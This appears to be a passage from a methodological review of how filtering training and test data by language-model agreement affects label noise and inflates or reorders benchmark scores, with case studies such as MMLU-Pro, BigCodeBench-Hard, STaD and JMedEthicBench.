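*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used far more answers per question. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question in each run. The questions came from AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The table compares the two larger models. Agreement is the average share of the 50 answers that match the most common one, and the last column is the rank correlation between agreement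 and whether the most common answer is right.

| Model and test | Agreement | Most common answer right | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPQA | 82% | 52% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 89% | 48% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, AIME | 46% | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 46% | 17% | 0.31 |

On GPQA, the largest model, GPT-4.1, agreed with itself most, but its agreement was the weakest guide to whether it was right. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 was supposed to be the stronger model but was no more accurate here, so the result doesn't show that agreement becomes less useful as accuracy rises. The results were similar in a smaller test of Claude models, where Opus 4.7 was the most consistent but slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.6, and its agreement was a weaker guide to correctness.

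Some of these "wrong" answers may be right. Ding notes that a few GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabelled, including one labelled B for which all four models in the comparison chose D. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on 48 questions fell from 50% to 29%.

The third study, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), found no such effect of option order in newer reasoning models. Ku had eight models answer questions from the American law school admission test five times each and took the majority answer. According to Ku, the strongest models make few errors and repeat them in all five answers, so voting can't correct them. The counts only partly support this. On a recent test with 77 questions, the six larger models made 17 errors in their first answers, and voting corrected five. On 1,037 older questions,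 GPT-5 made 28 errors at first, and voting corrected 18 without adding any. For the five most accurate models together, voting introduced 11 new errors but corrected 68 of 142 first-answer errors, so nearly half of those errors were slips that the model did not usually repeat.

### What more attempts can and can't correct

Repeated attempts remove random errors because a slip in one attempt is unlikely to recur in most of the others. They don't remove systematic errors, because the model's most common answer is then itself wrong. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a question 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the majority is wrong this often:

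| Attempts | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 15 | 95% |
| 25 | 98% |

For a model that is right 70% of the time, the same percentages give the chance that the majority is right. More attempts make the result more certain in both cases, and nothing in the votes tells the developer which case applies. Mouzouni gives a general formula for the number of attempts that is sure to be enough. If one answer has probability *p*, greater than one half, it wins the vote with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* after

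ln(1/*δ*) / (2(*p* − 0.5)²)

attempts. For *p* = 0.7 and 99% certainty, this is 58. The right answer doesn't need a majority, however. If it appears in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer exceeds 10%, it will eventually win.

An agreement filter that relies on the majority, such as Mistral's rule for Magistral, has this problem too. With 25 attempts at the question above, it discards the item 98% of the time if the label is right, and keeps it 98% of the time if the label contains the model's mistake. A filter that needs only one match almost certainly keeps the item in both cases, so it still lets the wrong label through.

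### Errors shared by different models

A second filtering model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who used another measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

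Wrong labels probably inflate the measured rate of shared errors. If a label is wrong and two models both give the right answer, their agreement counts as a shared error. Tang and colleagues estimate that about 6% of questions in heavily used parts of MMLU are faulty. If two models each disagree with 10% of the labels, such questions could account for more than half of their apparent errors. The effect is largest for the most accurate models, because they make the fewest real errors, so it may explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

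Large panels have the same limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Its items came from ChaosNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

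Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a false claim with probability *p*₁ and the second with probability *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models from five families, reading verdicts from both the models' written answers and their internal activity. With one method of reading internal activity, the correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Yet the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (9.8%). With another method, it was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

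The formula suggests choosing the second model for its accuracy as well as its family. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and *ρ* is 0.36, both models accept 4.2% of false claims. Using a second model from another family, with *ρ* = 0.26, lowers this to 3.3%. Using one that accepts only 5% of false claims lowers it from 4.2% to 2.9%, even if *ρ* stays at 0.36.

It can also estimate what a second filtering model would add. The first example of an agreement filter had 800 correct and 200 wrong labels, and the model reproduced 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The next table adds a second model with the same rates and keeps a label only if both models reproduce it. The table assumes that the correlations from Gorbett and colleagues carry over to matching labels, which nobody has measured.

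| Filter | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 640 | 20 | 3.0% |
| Two models, independent | 512 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Two models, *ρ* = 0.26 | 545 | 7 | 1.2% |
| Two models, *ρ* = 0.36 | 558 | 8 | 1.5% |

A realistic second model would roughly halve the share of wrong labels, while an independent one would cut it by almost 90%. Filtering with the realistic model would also remove another 80 to 95 sound items, which would tend to be the harder ones.

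### What the recorded label adds

Most of these studies test whether agreement among models can replace a label. An agreement filter also has a recorded label to compare with the model's answer. If the label is right and the model is consistently wrong, the filter discards a good item but adds no error to the dataset. A wrong label gets through only if the model makes the same mistake.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 four-option questions, 50 of them mislabelled, and a model answers 900 of the 1,000 correctly. Using the model's answers as labels would give 100 wrong labels. Now suppose the developer instead keeps only the questions where the model's answer matches the existing label, and the model's errors are unrelated to the labelling errors. The model then fails on 5 of the 50 mislabelled questions and picks the labelled option on about 2 of those 5, so about 2 of the 857 kept labels are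 wrong. The filter also discards 95 correctly labelled questions that the model got wrong.

The protection is weaker if people and models find the same questions confusing. If the model failed on half of the mislabelled questions and chose the labelled option in 60% of those cases, 15 of the 890 kept labels (1.7%) would be wrong. That is still much better than 100 in 1,000, but eight times worse than if the errors were unrelated.

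The label adds least when it isn't independent of the filtering model. This can happen in several ways:

- A model wrote the label, as with the corrections in ToolPRMBench and much of the synthetic mathematics data. RankJudge gives a sense of how strong such ties can be. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges on pairs it had written itself but seventh on pairs written by Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus rose from eleventh to third.
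- The model remembers the label from training, as GPT-5.2 may have done with the Django parameter.
- The prompt reveals the label, so the model only has to approve it.

A developer can test a match on a claim by also asking the model about the opposite claim. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check needs no label. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. A filter could reject a SUPPORT match if the model also answers SUPPORT to the opposite claim. The check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

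## Test sets chosen by models' answers

In a test set, self-consistency bias changes the models' scores, and it can change which model comes out ahead.

### How much a filter inflates scores

Suppose every label in a pool is correct, and a developer keeps each item that the filtering model answers correctly in a single attempt. Let *p* be the filtering model's chance of matching the label on a given item, and *q* another model's chance on the same item. An item with *p* = 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying and one with *p* = 0.5 only a 50% chance, so the kept set contains too many items with a high *p*. Weighting each item by its chance of staying gives the expected scores when both models attempt the kept items afresh:

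filtering model's score = E[*p*²] / E[*p*] = E[*p*] + Var(*p*) / E[*p*]

other model's score = E[*pq*] / E[*p*] = E[*q*] + Cov(*p*, *q*) / E[*p*]

Here E is the average over the original pool, Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance. The covariance is positive if both models tend to do well on the same items.

In an extreme example, the filtering model's chance of answering correctly, *p*, is 0.9 on 500 items and 0.5 on another 500, and the other model's chance, *q*, is the reverse. Both models average 70%. The filter keeps about 450 of the items the filtering model is better at and 250 of the rest. When both models answer these 700 items again, the filtering model gets about 530 right (75.7%) and the other model about 450 (64.3%). The filter has created an 11-point gap between two equally accurate models, although every label is correct.

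If the developer reuses the answers from the filtering run, the filtering model scores 100%, because only the items it matched were kept. Fresh attempts remove only the advantage that comes from lucky matches. A model that always answers a question the same way has a *p* of either 0 or 1, so it would score 100% on fresh attempts too. In Ding's experiment, 89% of GPT-4.1's answers to science questions agreed with its most common answer to the same question, so a fresh run would remove only a limited part of such a model's advantage.

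Real models rarely differ as much as the two in the example. They usually share many errors, so the covariance is usually positive and the filter also raises the other model's score. If *q* equals *p* on every item, both models score 75.7%, and the test is too easy but still ranks them correctly.

Another model can gain more from the filtering than the filtering model does. Suppose *p* is 0.8 on half the items and 0.6 on the rest, while *q* is 1.0 on the first half and 0.4 on the second. Both models again average 70%, but on the kept set the filtering model scores 71.4% and the other 74.3%. The other model gains more because its success depends more strongly on whatever makes an item hard for both.

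The filtering rule also matters. The next table applies three rules to the example in which the two models have opposite strengths.

| Matches required | Items kept | Filtering model | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| At least 1 of 4 | 97% | 70.6% | 69.4% |
| 1 of 1 | 70% | 75.7% | 64.3% |
| All 4 | 36% | 86.5% | 53.5% |

Requiring the model's answer to match the label every time protects best against wrong labels, but it produces by far the largest bias. Developers can accept this trade-off more easily for a training set than for a test set.

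### Which part of a rise is legitimate

When a filter removes wrong labels, some of the rise in scores is legitimate, because models had been losing points on those items for answering correctly. Suppose the pool in the example also contains 100 items with wrong labels that neither model ever reproduces.

| | Before filtering | Only the wrong labels removed | Agreement filter (1 of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
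| Filtering model | 63.6% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Other model | 63.6% | 70.0% | 64.3% |

Removing only the 100 wrong labels would raise both models' scores by 6.4 points, which is a legitimate correction. The agreement filter also removes 300 correctly labeled items. As a result, the filtering model's score rises by 12.1 points, of which 5.7 are bias, while the other model's score rises by only 0.7. Someone who saw only the other model's scores might conclude that the original labels were correct.

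If the filtering model sometimes reproduces a wrong label, some mislabeled items stay in the test set. The filtering model's wrong answers to those items are then scored as correct, and a model that answers them correctly loses points.

The developer can find the legitimate part, like the noise rate, only by checking a sample of the discarded items by hand. They can then add the sound items back with the right weight and rescore the models.

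### The older practice of removing what models find easy

Some researchers have filtered test sets in the opposite direction, removing the items that models get right. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues studied one such method, AFLite. They suspected that models solve many items through accidental cues, such as words that happen to be common under one label. AFLite uses a language model to turn each item into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, tests them on the rest, removes the items whose labels they predict most reliably, and repeats. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, this lowered model accuracy from 92% to 62%, while people still did well.

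A harder test is useful when the best models are close to a perfect score, but the result also depends on which model is used for filtering. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied AFLite to four test sets with each of 18 models. Stronger filtering models generally produced harder tests. On one set with three possible labels, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

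The models' ranking also depended on which model had done the filtering, and models built on the same base as the filtering model did especially badly. Phang and colleagues suggest that the ranking may have been unstable because, when all the scores are close to chance, a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

They also found that AFLite kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depend heavily on disputed labels. An agreement filter tends to remove such items.

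### Why a panel member's own vote counts against it

More recent benchmarks use a panel of models and drop the questions that too many of the models solve. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, keeps only tasks that fewer than half of a panel solved and that met other criteria. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU, leaves out questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) measures how much such rules disadvantage the models on the panel.

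Suppose a panel has four members and a task stays in the test set only if fewer than two of them solve it. Member A's answer affects the outcome only for tasks that exactly one of the other three solves. Those tasks stay if A fails them and are removed if A solves them.

Li turns this into a formula by comparing the panel with one in which an outside model has taken A's seat:

penalty = [*e* × *s* + *l* × (1 − *s*)] / *n*

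Here *e* is the number of tasks that stay only if A votes, *l* the number that stay only if the outsider votes, *n* the number that stay if A votes, and *s* A's score on the tasks that the outsider's panel keeps. None of these can be negative, and *s* is at most 1, so A's own vote cannot raise its score. This holds for any panel, threshold or set of tasks, as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

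For example, the panel that includes the outsider might keep 100 tasks, of which A solves 30. If A replaces the outsider, the panel drops 4 tasks that A solves and adds 6 that A fails. A then solves 26 of 102 tasks, or 25.5%, so its vote lowers its score by 4.5 points.

### How large the penalty is

Li drew random panels from archived results and applied the published voting rules to measure typical penalties. Li compared a member's score when an outsider replaced it with its score when the same outsider replaced another member.

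| Panel size | BigCodeBench | MMLU, with MMLU-Pro's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 models | 4.07 points | 6.48 points |
| 64 models | | 1.03 points |
| 96 models | 0.39 points | |

On BigCodeBench, the penalty was roughly inversely proportional to the size of the panel. On MMLU, it fell more slowly as the panel grew. Each member's vote decides fewer tasks in a larger panel, so using a large panel is a simple way to limit the penalty to each member.

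Enlarging the panel is less effective against the influence of related models. When Li replaced a member together with the other panel members from its line, such as several versions of Llama, the penalty was larger than when replacing the member alone. This additional penalty did not shrink steadily as panels grew, because larger random panels also contained more models from the same line. It stayed between 0.09 and 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and between 0.25 and 1.26 points on MMLU.

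The penalty also extends to answers that were not used in the vote. BigCodeBench has each task in two formats, one with detailed documentation and one with a shorter, plain-language instruction. When panels of eight models voted with their answers to the detailed format, members lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 points on their answers to the short format. For panels of 4 to 64 models, whichever format was used for voting, the loss on the other format was 31% to 34% of the loss on the voting format. Running the models again under somewhat different conditions therefore removed about two-thirds of the effect.

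The selection also affected related models that never voted. For each of seven model lines, Li compared panels of eight that had four members from the line with panels that had only one. On tasks kept by the panels with four members, the line's other models scored 0.66 points lower relative to similar models from other lines (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). The effect is small, and for one line, Mistral, it was too uncertain to count as detected. Still, excluding only the voting models from a ranking does not quite remove the bias.

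These effects are hard to see in the published BigCodeBench-Hard, which has 148 of the original 1,140 tasks. When Li compared every pair of models on both sets, 935 of 11,628 pairs changed order. Random selections of 148 tasks typically reordered 615 to 975 pairs, so the changes could come entirely from having fewer tasks.

### What happened on MMLU-Pro's questions

MMLU-Pro kept 6,580 of the 14,042 original MMLU questions after filtering them by the answers of eight models. Those answers are not available, but Li found archived MMLU results for five of the eight models. These results come from runs separate from the filtering, so using them resembles testing the models again. Between the full set and the kept questions, the five models' accuracy dropped 1.68 points more than that of other models with similar overall accuracy. Li calculated the same figure for 53,130 groups of five models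 that had taken no part in the filtering, and none reached 1.68.

Individual models differed widely from the average. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, while Yi-6B gained 1.06. The Llama-2 models probably lost the most because four of the eight votes came from that line. A similar calculation on MMLU-Pro's rewritten questions, which have up to ten options, gave a loss of 1.57 points. But about one in seven groups of models not involved in the filtering showed a loss at least as large, so this is weak evidence that the filter had an effect.

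The ranking also changed, although mostly among weak models. Of the 2,775 possible pairs of 75 models, 261 changed order on the kept questions, compared with typically 16 to 39 for random selections with the same mix of subjects. Many of these models scored close to 25% on the kept questions, about what guessing would give. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is normal for a random selection.

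Li also tried to separate the panel's influence from difficulty by drawing random selections that matched the kept questions in subject, estimated difficulty and position of the right answer. Among 770 pairs of one Llama-2-7b descendant and one uninvolved model, the order changed in 315, compared with 34 to 44 in the matched selections. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the Llama-2-7b descendants' losses. However, the matching was imperfect, and the matched questions were still up to two points easier for the stronger models. MMLU-Pro's makers also reviewed the questions after the filter, and their release doesn't show which questions each step removed, so the figures describe the two steps together.

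### What carries over to filters that keep successes

The argument about votes also works in reverse. Suppose the filter keeps a task if at least two of four members solve it. Member A's vote again matters only when exactly one of the others solves the task, but now the filter keeps the task if A solves it and removes it if A fails. A's vote can therefore never lower its score on the answers used for the vote. With a single filtering model, every item depends on that model's vote, so it scores 100% on those answers.

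For other answers, such as those to a new prompt or from a related model, the algebra doesn't determine the direction of the bias in either case. A filter that keeps successes plausibly raises the scores of these answers too, because in the BigCodeBench results a model tends to succeed on the same tasks in both formats. A larger panel should again reduce each member's influence.

The effect sizes don't carry over to most agreement filters in claim verification and mathematics, which use one or two models, because Li measured only filters that keep failures, with panels of at least four. The effect also depends on the ratio of items exactly at the threshold to items kept, which will differ between a rule that keeps hard items and one that keeps easy ones. Model rankings may also be disordered near the top of the scale, as they are near the guessing level. If a filter leaves every strong model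 with a score between 97% and 99%, a handful of items determines their order.

### STaD: when a rise in accuracy looks like cleaner data

Some benchmark builders have checked how their filter changed the data. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) examines which reasoning steps small models get wrong. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, broke each problem into steps and wrote versions of the problem that reveal the results of the first step, the first two steps and so on. *STaD* kept a problem only if GPT-OSS-120B reached the recorded answer in every version.

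They then compared the accuracy of a smaller model, Granite 3.3 8B, on the original and the kept problems. The last column is calculated from their counts by subtraction.

| Test set | Problems kept | Granite on all problems | Granite on kept problems | Discarded problems that Granite solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToT Arithmetic (dates and times) | 1,448 of 1,850 | 30.2% | 32.5% | 88 of 402 (22%) |
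| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,176 of 1,319 | 88.9% | 91.2% | 99 of 143 (69%) |
| Math-Hard (competition problems) | 773 of 1,324 | 36.6% | 46.4% | 126 of 551 (23%) |

Granite's accuracy would rise whether the filter removed ambiguous or noisy problems or hard ones, so the comparison doesn't show which kind it mainly removed. An and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that it was mainly ambiguous or noisy problems. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the kept Math-Hard problems may be easier than the original ones, which seems the better explanation.

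The last column supports it. Granite rarely reaches a wrong recorded answer by accident, so most of the discarded problems it solved probably had correct labels. On GSM8K, Granite solved more than two-thirds of the discarded problems. These problems can't all have been too hard for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Besides noise and difficulty, a third reason for a mismatch may be that GPT-OSS-120B split the problems badly or put a wrong intermediate result into one of the versions.

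The Math-Hard problems come from the MATH collection, and the audit by Qiu and Agarwal found faults in 2.7% of that collection's hardest problems. At that rate, about 36 of the 1,324 Math-Hard problems would be faulty, and at least 515 of the 551 discarded ones (93%) would be sound. If Granite had failed all 36 faulty problems, removing only those would raise its accuracy from 36.6% to 37.7%. Noise would then account for about one of the 9.8 points.

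This does little harm to the study's purpose, because An and colleagues did not rank GPT-OSS-120B against other models. But their Math-Hard results come from problems that are easier than the full set.

### JMedEthicBench: comparing model families

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *JMedEthicBench* to test whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. They had models write 3,350 requests and gave these to five other models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They kept the 1,935 requests (58%) that at least two of the five refused. This is an agreement filter in which every item has the same label, "should be refused", and two matches out of five are enough to keep an item.

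The rule removes harmless requests, which don't belong in the test, but it also removes harmful requests that the models failed to refuse, which would be among the most informative. It could also favour the five families whose answers it uses, since it keeps requests that only the Claude and GPT models refuse but drops those that only Grok-4 and Kimi-K2 would refuse.

Liu and colleagues looked for such an advantage by comparing 15 models from the five families with three from other families. Scores range from 1 (least safe) to 10 (safest).

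| Family | Models tested | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Outside the filter (Grok-4, GLM-4.5, Kimi-K2) | 3 | 6.17 |

Only two of the five families scored well above the outside models, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the groups (*p* = 0.30). Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT models are simply safer, which may well be true. But with three outside models, the test could detect only a very large bias. Their 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points.

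Testing more outside models would make the comparison more precise but wouldn't separate the filter's effect from real differences in safety. Gemini's models may have gained from the filter despite their low average, since they might have scored even lower on an unfiltered test. The comparison within the Claude family has the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model used in both the filter and the test, scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1's 9.36, but Opus is the larger model and might have led by more without the filter.

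A better check, as with the HOVER set that GPT-4o filtered, would compare each model's scores with and without the rejected items, after people had removed the harmless requests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out a remaining effect, and recommend validating requests with human annotators or fully independent models.

They also checked whether models do better on conversations written by their own family. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference, and Claude models did about a point worse. But in translation, a model seems to benefit from writing its own test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages and judged all three models' translations into English. On average, each model ranked itself first, though the advantage was smaller when a separate scoring program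 judged the translations. The conversation results may differ because a model that is good at writing difficult conversations also makes the test harder for itself.

### An engagement study with a human check

*Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses video clips of people learning online. Each clip's label is a subjective judgement of how engaged the person seems. A vision model, InternVL2-8B, answered 15 questions about each clip, such as whether the person often glances away, and then chose a level of engagement. The clip was accepted if the model's choice matched the label and rejected otherwise. In EngageNet, a dataset with four engagement levels, the model accepted 485 of the 1,071 validation clips.

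The researchers then scored several ordinary video classifiers on both groups and had ten people label 50 of the EngageNet clips.

| Share of labels matched | Accepted clips | Rejected clips |
|---|---|---|
| TCCT-Net (a classifier), EngageNet | 82.1% | 58.0% |
| Three other classifiers, EngageNet | 64.5% to 68.3% | 46.7% to 51.2% |
| TCCT-Net, PAFE (two levels) | 95.9% | 17.5% |
| Ten people, 50 EngageNet clips | 42.0% | 50.5% |

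Vedernikov and colleagues take the classifiers' lower scores on rejected clips as a sign of label noise. But the scores would also be lower if the rejected clips were harder, or if the classifiers shared biases with InternVL2.

Shared habits are a serious possibility for PAFE, where the only labels are "focused" and "not focused". Because there are only two labels, a classifier that misses the label of a rejected clip must have agreed with InternVL2. TCCT-Net therefore agreed with InternVL2 on over 80% of the rejected clips and nearly all the accepted ones. If one program selected the clips, another was tested on them, and both always answered "focused", the gap in accuracy would be even larger. The second program would score 100% on accepted clips and 0% on rejected ones, even if every label were right.

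The human check is more informative, because these people had no part in the filtering. If the accepted labels were cleaner, people's answers should have matched them more often, but they matched less often. This was also true when answers one level away counted as matches (82.5% on accepted clips and 95.0% on rejected ones). With only 50 clips, the difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the accepted labels were worse, but it does make the classifiers' results poor evidence that they were cleaner.

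In their proposed training method, Vedernikov and colleagues treat a label as ambiguous only if InternVL2's choice is one level away from it. If the choice is two or three levels away, they trust the label, because they assume that InternVL2 is usually wrong in such cases.

### Making the bias measurable

A benchmark's users can correct for a filter only if they know how it worked. Li recommends that a release name the models on the panel and their model families, state the filtering rule and how it treats ties, and include each model's result on every item. Anyone who publishes a ranking should report results for the panel models and their relatives separately from the rest.

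Test builders can also choose items with one group of models and rank only the others. Li describes a study by Zheng and Yang, who split models by owner, selected items with one half and scored the other half. This prevents a model from directly influencing its own test, but related models may still influence it, because different owners often build on the same base model.

For an agreement filter, the most useful addition would be the discarded items and the filtering model's answers, so that other researchers can measure the bias. The developer already has this data once the filter has run.
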